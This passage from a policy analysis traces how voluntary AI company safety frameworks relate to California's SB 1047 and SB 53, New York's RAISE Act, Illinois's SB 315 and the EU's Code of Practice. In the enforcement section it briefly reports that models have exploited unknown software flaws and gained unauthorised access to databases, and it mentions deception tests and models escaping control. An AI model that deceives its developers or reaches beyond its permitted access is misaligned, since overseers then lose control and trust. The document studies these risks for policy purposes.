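| Publish a safety framework | Seoul, by February 2025 | A framework before training, specific enough to check |
| Protect model weights | White House and Seoul | Legal penalties |
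| Hold back a model that is too dangerous | Seoul | A court could overrule the company's judgement |
| Report safety incidents | General promise to share information about risks | A 72-hour deadline |
| Be able to shut a model down | None | The whole duty |
| Hire an outside auditor every year | None | The whole duty |
| Check customers who rent enough computing power to train a covered model | None | The whole duty |

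The Seoul promise was stricter than SB 1047 in one respect, because it covered developing a dangerous model as well as releasing it. The bill's ban on unreasonable risk exempted training and testing.

The bill would also have given the voluntary frameworks some legal force. To decide whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court could have compared its protocol with those of companies with similarly powerful models. A company with an unusually weak framework would therefore have been easier to sue. But if the whole industry had weakened its frameworks, this standard would have fallen too.

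### "What they have repeatedly committed to perform"

Wiener argued that the bill mainly required companies to keep their word. In a July letter to the investors Y Combinator and Andreessen Horowitz, *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* (2024), he wrote that AI labs had already agreed to the White House commitments. He said the bill would put such measures into law because voluntary promises "may shift and change" as companies get new leaders and face new competition.

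The next month Senator Wiener wrote to Zoe Lofgren, a Democratic member of Congress from California who opposed the bill. In the letter, *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (2024), he said the bill's central aim was to make the largest labs carry out the safety evaluations they had "repeatedly committed to perform".

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, gave a reason to doubt that companies would keep such promises without a law. In CalMatters' *Why Silicon Valley is trying so hard to kill this AI regulation* (2024), he described an alleged 2022 breach of OpenAI's internal safety procedures, in which Microsoft gave a few thousand users in India an early OpenAI model without approval. He thought the bill would have prevented the breach or led an employee to report it. Wiener's warning about competition also looks reasonable in hindsight, since in 2026 Anthropic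 gave competition as its reason for dropping its duty to pause training.

SB 1047 went beyond the companies' promises, which did not include annual audits, customer checks or penalties based on the cost of a model. A company could therefore oppose the bill and still intend to do the testing it had promised.

### Who cited the commitments against the bill?

A business coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce made the most direct use of the commitments. The Chamber's *Floor Alert* (2024), which in late August urged legislators to vote no, called for a national approach and said this was why many of its members had signed the White House commitments. It added that "the federal government IS acting", and cited draft guidance from the US AI Safety Institute, part of the federal standards agency NIST.

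This was a weak argument for relying on the voluntary commitments, which the White House had presented as a first step towards binding rules. The institute's guidance was also voluntary.

In May, the same coalition had used the commitments differently, in a letter on behalf of ten business groups published by SIIA (2024), the software industry's association. It complained that the bill was "more far-reaching than anything seen to date in voluntary commitments", federal guidance or foreign laws. The coalition argued for delay, which left room for a later law. It wanted NIST to finish its standards first, and said that legislators could then consider safety protocols based on them.

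OpenAI (2024) argued for federal regulation in a letter to Wiener on 21 August. It said that chemical, biological and nuclear risks were national security matters, and that a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation and drive companies out of California. It cited the White House commitments twice, as part of a list of federal and international efforts, and wrote that they had "reinforced our existing practices". OpenAI did not mention its own safety framework.

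Wiener replied that OpenAI had not criticised "a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). This is a little unfair, since OpenAI did object to making state bodies responsible for enforcing the safety protocols. But the federal regulation OpenAI supported was also less demanding than it sounded. None of the three bills in Congress that it supported in its letter would have required it to test a model. OpenAI described one as backing the AI Safety Institute, another as widening access to research resources and the third as training workers.

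Meta and Google gave other reasons for opposing the bill. CalMatters quotes Google's warning that it would make California "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions" for developing AI. Meta said in June that the bill would discourage companies from releasing open-weight models, which anyone can download. The Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI* reports that Meta also objected to "a mandate to meet standards that don't exist" and said industry and governments were still working out which tests to use. A month earlier, in Seoul, Meta had promised to set its own risk thresholds.

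Investors who opposed the bill barely mentioned the voluntary commitments. In a 14-page letter, Andreessen Horowitz (2024) argued that the bill would burden startups, expose developers to new lawsuits and criminal penalties, and unconstitutionally interfere with trade between states. The letter called the bill unnecessary on the grounds that existing law already prohibited making weapons of mass destruction and carrying out large cyberattacks. More than 130 startup founders signed a Y Combinator letter that criticized the bill's vague language and said developers could go to jail for failing to foresee misuse. Wiener answered that the bill's perjury penalty applied only to deliberate lies, and the legislature later removed that penalty.

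Some critics supported the bill's aims. Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face (2024), which all work on openly available AI, wanted the bill changed so that it would not harm open-source developers. NetChoice (2024), a technology trade group, doubted the danger itself, writing in a letter asking for a veto that there were no real examples of people misusing these models to cause mass casualties.

Members of Congress mostly based their objections on the state of the science and the role of the federal government. In a letter published by House Science Committee Democrats (2024), Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, wrote that the bill depended on voluntary guidance from industry and NIST "which does not yet exist". After the legislature amended the bill, Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) welcomed its new public reporting requirements but still opposed it, arguing that it lacked evidence, that it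 would discourage open models and that states should defer to Congress. By then, eight House Democrats from California had written to Newsom, and former Speaker Nancy Pelosi called the bill "well-intentioned but ill informed".

The opponents therefore disagreed about voluntary standards. OpenAI and the chamber cited them as signs of progress, while Meta and Lofgren complained that they did not exist yet. Both claims could be true if the standards were still being developed, which would be a reason to wait. Wiener replied that legislators who waited for completely clear standards would never pass anything.

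### Anthropic's change of position

Anthropic used the companies' frameworks as an argument in favour of the bill. In July it had said it would support SB 1047 if the legislature amended it. It objected mainly to a proposed state agency, the Frontier Model Division, whose guidance could lead to penalties before any harm had occurred. Anthropic thought this was too rigid while safety methods were changing quickly.

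In August, an Assembly committee removed the proposed Frontier Model Division from the bill and narrowed the state's power to act before harm occurred. On 21 August, Anthropic (2024) told Governor Newsom that the bill's benefits now "likely outweigh its costs", but said it was not certain and did not ask him to sign. It still had concerns about the audits, the short deadlines for reporting incidents and the attorney general's power to seek court orders before any harm.

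Anthropic wrote that the bill's protocols were similar to the frameworks of several leading developers, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. But some companies had no framework, others were vague about theirs, and nothing prevented a company from misleading the public about its tests. Outsiders also had no way to check whether companies followed their plans. Anthropic therefore thought that requiring companies to have a framework and be honest about it would be a major improvement, as long as each company could decide the details.

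This position suited Anthropic, which already had a framework and would have had to change less than a competitor without one. It is still good evidence that the frameworks helped the bill's case, because a company that had written one told the governor that the duty was feasible.

Voluntary action may also have weakened the bill before the veto. Anthropic argued that companies knew best which safety practices worked, and the legislature accepted many of its amendments. However, the business coalition had also attacked the Frontier Model Division, and Wiener had said in July that he was open to dropping it. Anthropic's framework may have made its advice more credible, but the letters do not show that legislators took the advice because of the framework.

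### What the veto rested on

Newsom objected that the bill covered only expensive models. Smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, so the law could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system operated in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data, and that it would apply strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large model.

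Newsom's third objection was that the bill was not based on an empirical analysis of how AI systems and their abilities were developing. He cited the AI Safety Institute's work on guidance about national security risks, and risk analyses by California agencies, as examples of expert work that could inform policymakers.

That reference to the institute is the closest Newsom comes in the message to relying on voluntary standards. He presented the institute's guidance as evidence for policymaking and did not claim that it made a law unnecessary. Because companies could ignore the guidance, the veto could still be read as a preference for voluntary federal standards over a binding state law. But Newsom also wrote that "safety protocols must be adopted", that bad actors must face enforceable consequences, and that California cannot wait for a catastrophe before it acts. These statements suggest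 that he did not think the companies' own frameworks were sufficient.

The table compares the main objections with the veto message.

| Objection | Who raised it | Veto message |
|---|---|---|
| Size and cost are poor measures of risk | California Chamber of Commerce, Andreessen Horowitz | A main reason |
| The bill regulates the technology instead of risky uses | California Chamber of Commerce, SIIA | A main reason |
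| The science or evidence is too weak | Lofgren and Eshoo, NetChoice, Meta | A main reason |
| The federal government should regulate instead | OpenAI, Lofgren and Eshoo | Rejected as a general rule |
| The bill would harm open-weight models | Meta, Andreessen Horowitz, Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face | Not mentioned |
| Developers would be liable for other people's misuse | California Chamber of Commerce, SIIA | Not mentioned |
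| Companies have already made commitments | California Chamber of Commerce, OpenAI | Not mentioned |

Newsom wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did not act, which contradicts OpenAI's central argument that regulation should be left to the federal government. He also objected to the size threshold for a different reason than the investors did. Andreessen Horowitz feared that it would soon cover startups, whereas Newsom complained that it left out smaller models, which is an argument for a broader law.

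### How much can the frameworks explain?

Legislators heard the argument about commitments and voted for the bill by large margins. The encyclopedia article *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* gives the final votes as 48 to 16 in the Assembly and 30 to 9 in the Senate. If the commitments helped defeat SB 1047, they must have influenced Governor Newsom.

A veto message may leave out some of a governor's reasons. Newsom did not mention open-weight models either, although their developers' objections were prominent throughout the campaign and could easily have mattered. The message's similarity to the chamber's arguments suggests that lobbying had some influence. But Newsom had warned in May, before most of these letters, that California could put itself in "a perilous position" if it regulated too much, so he might have reached the same conclusions without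 the lobbying.

Still, the three objections in the message would have applied even if no company had published a framework. The bill would still have selected models by size and cost and ignored how people used them. The complaint about evidence might even have been stronger, because Wiener and Anthropic could not have pointed to existing practice to show that the duties were workable.

Federal voluntary measures more plausibly had some influence. They gave opponents examples of national action when Congress had passed no law on the subject, and Newsom cited one of them. But opponents also had the example of President Biden's October 2023 executive order, which required developers of the riskiest models to notify the government and share their safety test results. Their argument about federal action therefore did not depend entirely on voluntary measures.

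The documents therefore suggest that the companies' own frameworks contributed little to the veto and that federal voluntary guidance contributed modestly. They contain nothing like GAO's explanation that the derivatives dealers' code had made it less urgent for Congress to act. Any delay was short, since Newsom commissioned an expert report after the veto and signed a narrower law, SB 53, a year later.

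## Did company safety frameworks become the basis of state laws?

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require the largest frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Companies were already publishing frameworks voluntarily, and California's legislature acknowledged this in its law. None of the three states adopted the companies' promise to stop if a model became too dangerous. But Illinois added a yearly outside audit, which neither the White House nor the Seoul commitments included.

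### Practice first, law later

Wildeford's *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, written during the Paris AI summit of February 2025, describes voluntary codes as an early stage of regulation. First, a company writes an internal policy, as Anthropic did in 2023. Governments and companies then agree on broad goals, as they did at the White House and in Seoul. Companies work out how to meet the goals, and the methods that work become normal practice. If some companies ignore these methods, or the methods prove insufficient, legislators can make them compulsory and add further duties.

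Wildeford cites aviation as a precedent, where airlines adopted safety practices through their associations and federal regulators later built on them. Good rules are hard to write for harms nobody has seen yet. If several companies already run a test, legislators know it is feasible.

A voluntary practice can also gain some legal force without a new statute. In a negligence case, a court asks whether a company took reasonable care, and often looks at what similar companies do. Once most developers test for a particular danger, a developer that doesn't is easier to sue.

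Wildeford also gives reasons to doubt that AI will follow aviation's path. Airlines had decades to develop their standards, whereas AI is changing within a few years. Companies can drop a promise when keeping it would put them at a competitive disadvantage, and a bad enough accident would leave no chance to learn from it. Aviation is a favourable example because its voluntary practices did become law. India's tobacco companies, by contrast, wrote their code as an alternative to a law, and the law that eventually passed did not build on it.

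### From company frameworks to SB 53

After vetoing SB 1047, Governor Newsom commissioned a group of experts to write *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, published in June 2025. The report emphasised transparency and proposed evaluations by outside experts and protection for whistleblowers, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute. The study compares six state bills with the Seoul commitments, the EU's code of practice and a proposal for legislators that Anthropic published in 2025.

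The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026), a guide to implementing SB 53, takes its title from the California report's approach. Under that approach, companies design their own safety practices because they have much of the expertise, and they disclose the evidence behind those practices. Public bodies then check the companies' claims.

Senator Wiener added transparency duties and stronger whistleblower protections to SB 53 in July 2025 (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). In September, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) wrote that the bill "seeks to implement the report's recommendations" and was much narrower than SB 1047. A California Legislature analysis lists its official sponsors as the advocacy groups Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025.

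In the findings of SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the legislature noted as background that major developers had already made the creation, use and publication of frameworks "an industry best practice". But it also found that some developers' reporting was still inconsistent or insufficient, and concluded that reporting had to be mandatory and standardised.

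The table traces the law's main parts to earlier documents.

| Part of SB 53 | Where it appeared earlier |
|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | Company frameworks, Seoul commitments, SB 1047 |
| Set thresholds for dangerous abilities and apply safeguards | Company frameworks, Seoul commitments |
| Protect unreleased model weights | White House and Seoul commitments, SB 1047 |
| Publish the reasons for changing a framework | Seoul commitments |
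| Publish a report with each new model | White House commitments, companies' existing reports |
| Report serious incidents to the state | SB 1047 |
| Protect whistleblowers | SB 1047, the California report |
| Cover models above 10^26 computing operations | President Biden's 2023 executive order, SB 1047 |

SB 53's reporting requirement for new models is a particularly clear case of a law codifying company practice. Companies often release a model with a "system card" that describes its abilities, tests and risks. They can comply with the requirement by including the required information in that card, so a developer that was already publishing thorough cards has little new to write.

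SB 53 leaves out the Seoul promise to hold back a model that is too dangerous. It requires a company to describe how it reviews risks and safeguards when deciding whether to release a model, but it does not forbid the release. A company could therefore comply with the law even if its framework let executives release a model despite a serious risk, as long as it published and followed the framework.

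CSIS concludes that the state laws, the EU's rules and the companies' frameworks developed together between 2023 and 2025, because many of the same companies, academics and campaigners worked on all of them. Similar wording therefore does not prove that legislators simply copied the companies. Anthropic wrote its 2025 proposal while legislators were debating the state bills. SB 53 includes a requirement to protect model weights that the proposal lacked, so California did not simply adopt Anthropic's draft.

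A small group of people continues to move between policy research, AI companies and government. Since working on *Trust but Verify*, one writer has moved to Anthropic, another has joined the California agency that receives incident reports, and an adviser has moved to OpenAI.

### What the three laws require

Newsom presented SB 53 as a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. The next two states, New York and Illinois, largely followed it. New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, before California acted. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December, and the state then amended it to match California's law more closely. Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026).

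| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Mostly 1 January 2027 |
| Who must have a framework | Developers with a model above 10^26 operations and yearly revenue above $500 million | Same | Same |
| Publish the framework and follow it | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Report a serious incident | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
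| Report an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Within 24 hours | Within 24 hours | Within 24 hours |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | From 2028 |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

In all three states, only the attorney general can sue to enforce the law. The Illinois penalties in the table come from the Senate version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. That version repeats California's list of ten subjects a framework must cover, in the same order and almost word for word. The subjects include how the company tests for catastrophic risks, uses outside assessors, protects model weights and manages the risks of using a model internally before release.

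California and Illinois set a high threshold for "catastrophic risk". They define it as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will, in a single incident, contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion of property damage. The model would also have to help someone create or release a weapon of mass destruction, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escape its developer's or user's control.

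Few models may be large enough for the laws to cover. CSIS notes that in May 2026 the research group Epoch AI listed only three models above 10^26 operations: xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4 and OpenAI's GPT-4.5. On those estimates, SB 53 would not have covered Anthropic, whose policy was an early template for company frameworks. But outside estimates are uncertain because developers seldom publish how much computing they use. Anthropic has also published a framework to comply with the law. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions.

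### Who supported the laws?

Anthropic told Newsom in 2024 that SB 1047's benefits probably outweighed its costs, and it later endorsed SB 53. Other parts of the industry worked to narrow SB 53. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that the bill became weaker after technology companies lobbied, and that its authors traded away provisions on safety and liability.

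In New York, industry opposition helped remove several duties from the RAISE Act. After the state narrowed the bill, OpenAI and Anthropic expressed support for it and called for a federal law. Both companies also supported the Illinois bill, which passed the House unanimously and the Senate with five votes against, all from Republicans, according to the Daily Herald.

OpenAI opposed SB 1047 partly because it wanted Congress to regulate frontier AI instead of the states. By 2026 it endorsed the common state template as a basis for a national standard, an approach it called "reverse federalism", according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. The company may have found that the new laws mostly required what it already did, preferred three similar laws to many different ones, or wanted to prevent stricter ones. Its support therefore does not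 show which reading of the laws is right.

### The audit that survived in Illinois

SB 1047 would have required a yearly outside audit, and the California report recommended outside evaluation in 2025. Wiener's July amendments to SB 53 restored the audit requirement, but legislators removed it before the final vote. The final law only requires developers to describe how they use outside assessors and to disclose how much those assessors were involved in evaluating each new model, so a company that used none could report that.

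New York went through much the same process. An early version of the RAISE Act required outside audits, but the requirement met what CSIS calls "fierce opposition", and the final version left it out. In Illinois, state representative Didech had already proposed audits in another bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*. Didech also worked on SB 315, which kept the audit requirement.

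Under the Senate's version of SB 315, the auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result. The developer must provide the materials the auditor reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of its published documents. It must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. A developer can comply with equivalent federal rules instead, but only if those rules also require independent audits.

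The audit is a real check on whether a company keeps its promises, but the auditor examines whether the company has complied with the law and its own framework, not whether the framework is strict enough. In that respect, it resembles the compulsory certification of Responsible Care, which had no detectable effect on chemical plants' emissions. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher discusses the findings of the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies' safety policies, and similarly argues that a company with an easy framework would probably pass.

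### Do the laws strengthen the promises or limit what states demand?

On the more favourable reading, the states gave voluntary promises the legal force they had lacked. Before 2026, a company that ignored its framework mainly risked embarrassment. In August 2025, xAI published a framework that ruled out releasing any model that lied more than 50 per cent of the time on a particular test. A week later, according to Gallagher, it released a coding model that had scored 71.9 per cent. The company said the threshold did not apply because the model was for coding. If xAI did the same under SB 53, the attorney general could sue, and a court could decide whether that excuse was valid.

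SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those made reasonably and in good faith. It applies even to large developers that never signed a voluntary commitment, which reduces free riding. The Regulatory Review's *A New State and Federal Compact for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) favors the state laws over voluntary standards because companies have to obey them. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) similarly argues that compulsory transparency holds developers to their safety commitments, and that it is the right starting point because the technology changes too quickly for detailed rules.

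The less favourable reading is that states became unwilling to demand more than existing industry practice. CSIS finds that the most demanding state bills failed, while more modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law. It suggests that SB 53 had a "lock-in effect", in which other states moved towards California's version once California had settled on one that industry could accept.

New York provides the best evidence for this. In June 2025, its legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act that required reasonable safeguards and prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. It allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. After California passed SB 53, New York removed the prohibition and cut the maximum penalties by 90 per cent. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate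 As A Federal Standard* (2025) preferred the earlier New York version because it offered recourse against companies that fail to protect the public.

A legal duty to follow a framework may also encourage companies to put less in it, because specific promises are easier to break, and therefore riskier, than vague ones. According to Gallagher, to comply with SB 53, Anthropic published a separate document shortly before the law took effect instead of using its Responsible Scaling Policy. This document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, defines levels of risk but does not tie them to binding safeguards. Anthropic's more detailed promises therefore remained voluntary, and in February 2026 it dropped its promise to pause training.

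Even if the pause commitment had been in the compliance document, SB 53 would not have stopped Anthropic from removing it. A developer may change its framework at any time if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law requires a company to keep each promise until it withdraws it, but sets no minimum standard for those promises.

CSIS's finding is limited evidence about the effect of voluntary codes because it rests on only four bills with a known outcome. Three became law and one, SB 1047, was vetoed. SB 1047 exceeded industry practice by more than the others did, but it also differed in many other ways, including its much larger penalties and its duties for companies that rent out computing power. New York may also have weakened its bill because of lobbying, or because the federal government was threatening to override state laws. Without the frameworks, a state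 might have passed a stronger law or no law at all.

The Illinois audit also goes beyond what companies had promised in 2023 and 2024, so lawmakers were not strictly limited to existing practice. California may now go further too. In September 2026, Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend policies on mandatory independent verification, auditors working inside companies, emergency shutdowns and wider incident reporting, according to *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026). Two years earlier, he had vetoed a bill that would have required outside audits and the ability to shut models down.

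These developments fit Wildeford's account, in which a first law based on industry practice leads to stricter ones. They are still modest, since an order to write recommendations does not bind developers. California has also created a system of state-approved auditors, but using them is voluntary.

The two readings differ most on the prohibition on dangerous releases. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from general release because of the model's hacking ability, consistent with the Seoul promise. CSIS points out that no authority could have compelled Anthropic to do so, and that another company might have decided differently. The three state laws would not have given any authority the power to block the release.

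### Enforcement so far

Very little evidence exists about enforcement, because only California's law, SB 53, was in force during 2026. No penalty under it appears to be on public record as of early December. That could mean companies are complying, that the attorney general cannot see what happens inside them, or that their frameworks are too vague to violate.

Gallagher describes two disputes that arose after the law took effect. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model to reach the "high" level for hacking ability. OpenAI's framework seemed to require safeguards against such a model pursuing its own goals, and the company admitted in its safety report that its measures might not appear to meet that standard. OpenAI said the wording was ambiguous and the safeguards were meant only for models that could also work autonomously for long periods. Two outside commentators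 found the wording clear.

The other dispute concerned an updated version of Google's Deep Think, a mode that lets its Gemini 3 model reason for longer. The updated version scored 84.6 per cent on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework called for new evaluations after a material improvement, but the company first relied on its evaluation of the older model. It later said it had done additional safety evaluations, and published a report on a newer model a week after the update.

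These are a watchdog's allegations, and no court has ruled on them, but they show why a duty to follow a framework is hard to enforce when the company writes the framework, interprets it and holds most of the evidence. The maximum penalty of $1 million is also small. Gallagher reports that Anthropic's revenue was nearing $20 billion a year in early 2026, so the penalty would equal less than half an hour's revenue. A lawsuit could still embarrass a company or force it to disclose documents, which might worry it more than the fine.

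Incident reports may eventually provide better evidence, but SB 53 defines a "critical safety incident" narrowly. *Trust but Verify* notes that models have exploited unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases. Developers need not report such an event if nobody is hurt and the damage is limited, unless, for example, the model deceived its developer in a way that materially increased the risk of catastrophe. California's first public summary of incident reports, due on 1 January 2027, will combine and anonymise them, so readers will not learn which company had which incident.

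## How does the EU's voluntary code work inside a binding law?

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, imposes duties on companies that provide general-purpose AI models. A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to meet them. A company that refuses to sign the code must still obey the Act, so the code cannot replace the law. But the Act states these duties in very general terms, and the code's drafters had a large say in what those duties mean in practice.

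### What the Act asks of providers

Article 53 applies to every provider of a general-purpose model, meaning one that can do many different tasks. The provider must document how it built and tested the model, give companies that build on it the information they need, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of free open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless the models pose a "systemic risk".

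Article 55 adds duties for providers of models with systemic risk, roughly the most capable models, whose failure or misuse could cause large-scale harm. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in California's law. The provider must test the model, including by attacking it, assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents, and secure the model and the computers that hold it. The Act does not specify which tests to run, how much risk is acceptable, or which attackers the security must stop.

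Codes of practice are supposed to supply these details. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, must "encourage and facilitate" codes covering at least the duties in Articles 53 and 55, according to DATUREX's *Art. 56 AI Act*. The AI Office and a board of member states' representatives then assess whether a code is adequate. The Commission can also formally approve a code and give it "general validity" throughout the EU, according to the Future of Life Institute's copy of the Act.

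If no code was ready by 2 August 2025, or if the AI Office found the code inadequate, Article 56 allowed the Commission to write common rules itself. The experts drafted the code under this threat, but the Commission might not have carried it out, because it had no duty to act and a committee of member states would have voted on the rules.

A company that signs can show that it complies with the Act by following the code, but its legal duty is not reduced. In *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the European Commission promises signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty than if they proved compliance another way. Companies that do not sign have to demonstrate compliance "through other means", according to the Commission's *General FAQ*, and the Commission decides whether those means are adequate. In its July 2025 guidelines, the Commission warned that non-signatories might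 receive more requests for information and for access to their models, because the AI Office would know less about their activities. The Commission must also take a company's commitments under a code into account when it sets a fine.

### How the code was drafted

The chemical and derivatives industries wrote their own codes, but for the EU code the Commission appointed 13 independent experts, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, to lead four working groups. More than 1,000 participants contributed, among them model providers, small companies, academics, copyright holders and civil society organisations, according to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*. The experts published three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025 and the final text on 10 July, about ten weeks after the Act's deadline.

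The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) had two commitments for all providers and 16 for providers of models with systemic risk. It left out key performance indicators, the measures of progress that Article 56 suggests "as appropriate", and tightened the reporting commitments instead. The final code has 12 commitments, ten of them on safety and security. The experts combined some commitments, so the lower number does not necessarily make the code weaker.

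A more important change narrowed the risks that companies had to assess. Early drafts included large-scale discrimination among the main systemic risks, but the third draft moved it to a list of risks that companies only had to consider. Members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act protested that this made it voluntary to assess risks to fundamental rights and democracy. The final code requires companies to consider such risks when they look for systemic risks, but guarantees a full assessment of only four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, loss of human control, and harmful manipulation. The EU's 2003 agreement on law-making ruled out co-regulation where fundamental rights were at stake, but the 2016 agreement that replaced it has no such rule.

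In April 2025 two groups that monitor lobbying, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, accused the Commission of favouring industry. They reported that model providers had separate workshops with the experts, while most other participants could do little more than send written comments and vote on questions in large online meetings. Separate workshops are reasonable in one respect, since the companies run the tests and know what is feasible. But the workshops also make it hard for outsiders to tell whether the experts changed the text because of good evidence or because of pressure.

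A week before the code was published, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the AI developer Mistral, asked the Commission to postpone important parts of the AI Act for two years. The Commission refused, and the duties for general-purpose models took effect on schedule in August 2025.

### The safety chapter and company frameworks

The code's safety chapter requires each signatory with a systemic-risk model to write a safety framework, much as the Seoul commitments did. The framework has the if-then structure that Anthropic and other developers were already using, but with more of the details specified. When a signatory releases such a model, it must also send the AI Office a report explaining why it considers the remaining risk acceptable.

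| | Voluntary company frameworks | The code's safety chapter |
|---|---|---|
| Which risks to assess | The company chooses | Four compulsory risks, plus a search for others |
| How much risk is acceptable | The company decides | The company decides and justifies it to the AI Office |
| If the risk is too high | Often only a possible pause | No further development, release or use until the risk is acceptable |
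| Outside evaluators | Usually optional | Required, with exceptions |
| Serious incidents | Few fixed deadlines | First report to the AI Office within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Who sees the full framework | Usually the public | The AI Office |

The most striking difference is the duty not to proceed. Several developers have weakened or abandoned their own versions of it since 2024, and the American state laws omit it. A signatory to the EU code cannot drop the duty just because a competitor has not made the same promise.

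The code also tries to settle who inside a company is responsible for risk. According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a company must assign four jobs: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance that the system works. The company must describe these assignments in its framework and give the people assigned enough staff, money, information and computing power. This should make it clearer who can halt a release, which the Future of Life Institute found uncertain at Google DeepMind. But working out what the commitment probably requires took a separate legal analysis, which came 15 months after the code.

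Each company still sets its own risk thresholds. Suppose one developer treats a model as too dangerous if it helps a novice complete half the steps in making a pathogen, and another only if it helps with all of them. Both thresholds are measurable, which would improve on the vaguer company frameworks. The AI Office could tell the second developer that its threshold is too lax, but it would need enough expertise to win the argument.

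The public may also learn less under the code than under the Seoul commitments. Signatories must publish a summary of their framework only as far as this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. The AI Office sees the full version, which probably makes companies more candid, but outside critics have less material for checking the regulator's work.

### Who signed and who refused

The Commission announced 26 signatories on 1 August 2025, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). The Commission's website now lists 21 companies that have signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Many of the others are small and unlikely to have a model with systemic risk, so signing commits them to little on safety.

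Mistral, which signed the code, promised in Seoul to publish a safety framework but still had not done so by June 2026. If it provides a model with systemic risk, it now has to give the AI Office a framework, even if it never publishes one.

Meta refused to sign the code. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said in July 2025 that the code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond what the Act required. The first complaint is a little odd, since the Commission offers the code as a source of certainty and Meta still has to comply with the Act without it. The second is more plausible, because the code contains many specific procedures that are not in the Act, and a company might have a cheaper way to reach the same level of safety.

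xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. It said it supported AI safety but that other parts of the Act and the code were harmful to innovation, and it called the copyright provisions overreach. It must therefore show by other means that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright duties. The encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* notes that major Chinese developers, including Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek, had not signed either.

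Meta still has the legal duty even though it refused to sign the code, so it is not a free rider like the one in Dawson and Segerson's model. It gains from refusing only if the Commission accepts something less demanding from Meta than the code requires of its competitors.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission could not enforce the duties for general-purpose models until 2 August 2026, a year after they began. Providers of models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can now demand information, evaluate models, require changes and restrict access to the market. It can also fine a provider up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion of yearly revenue, the maximum fine would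 be $600 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, told reporters that some developers of the most advanced models had to explain how they protected their models from theft, how much access they gave outside evaluators and how they monitored use after release. The Commission also asked more than 30 companies about copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. It did not send the security questions to some providers because it had already been in close contact with them.

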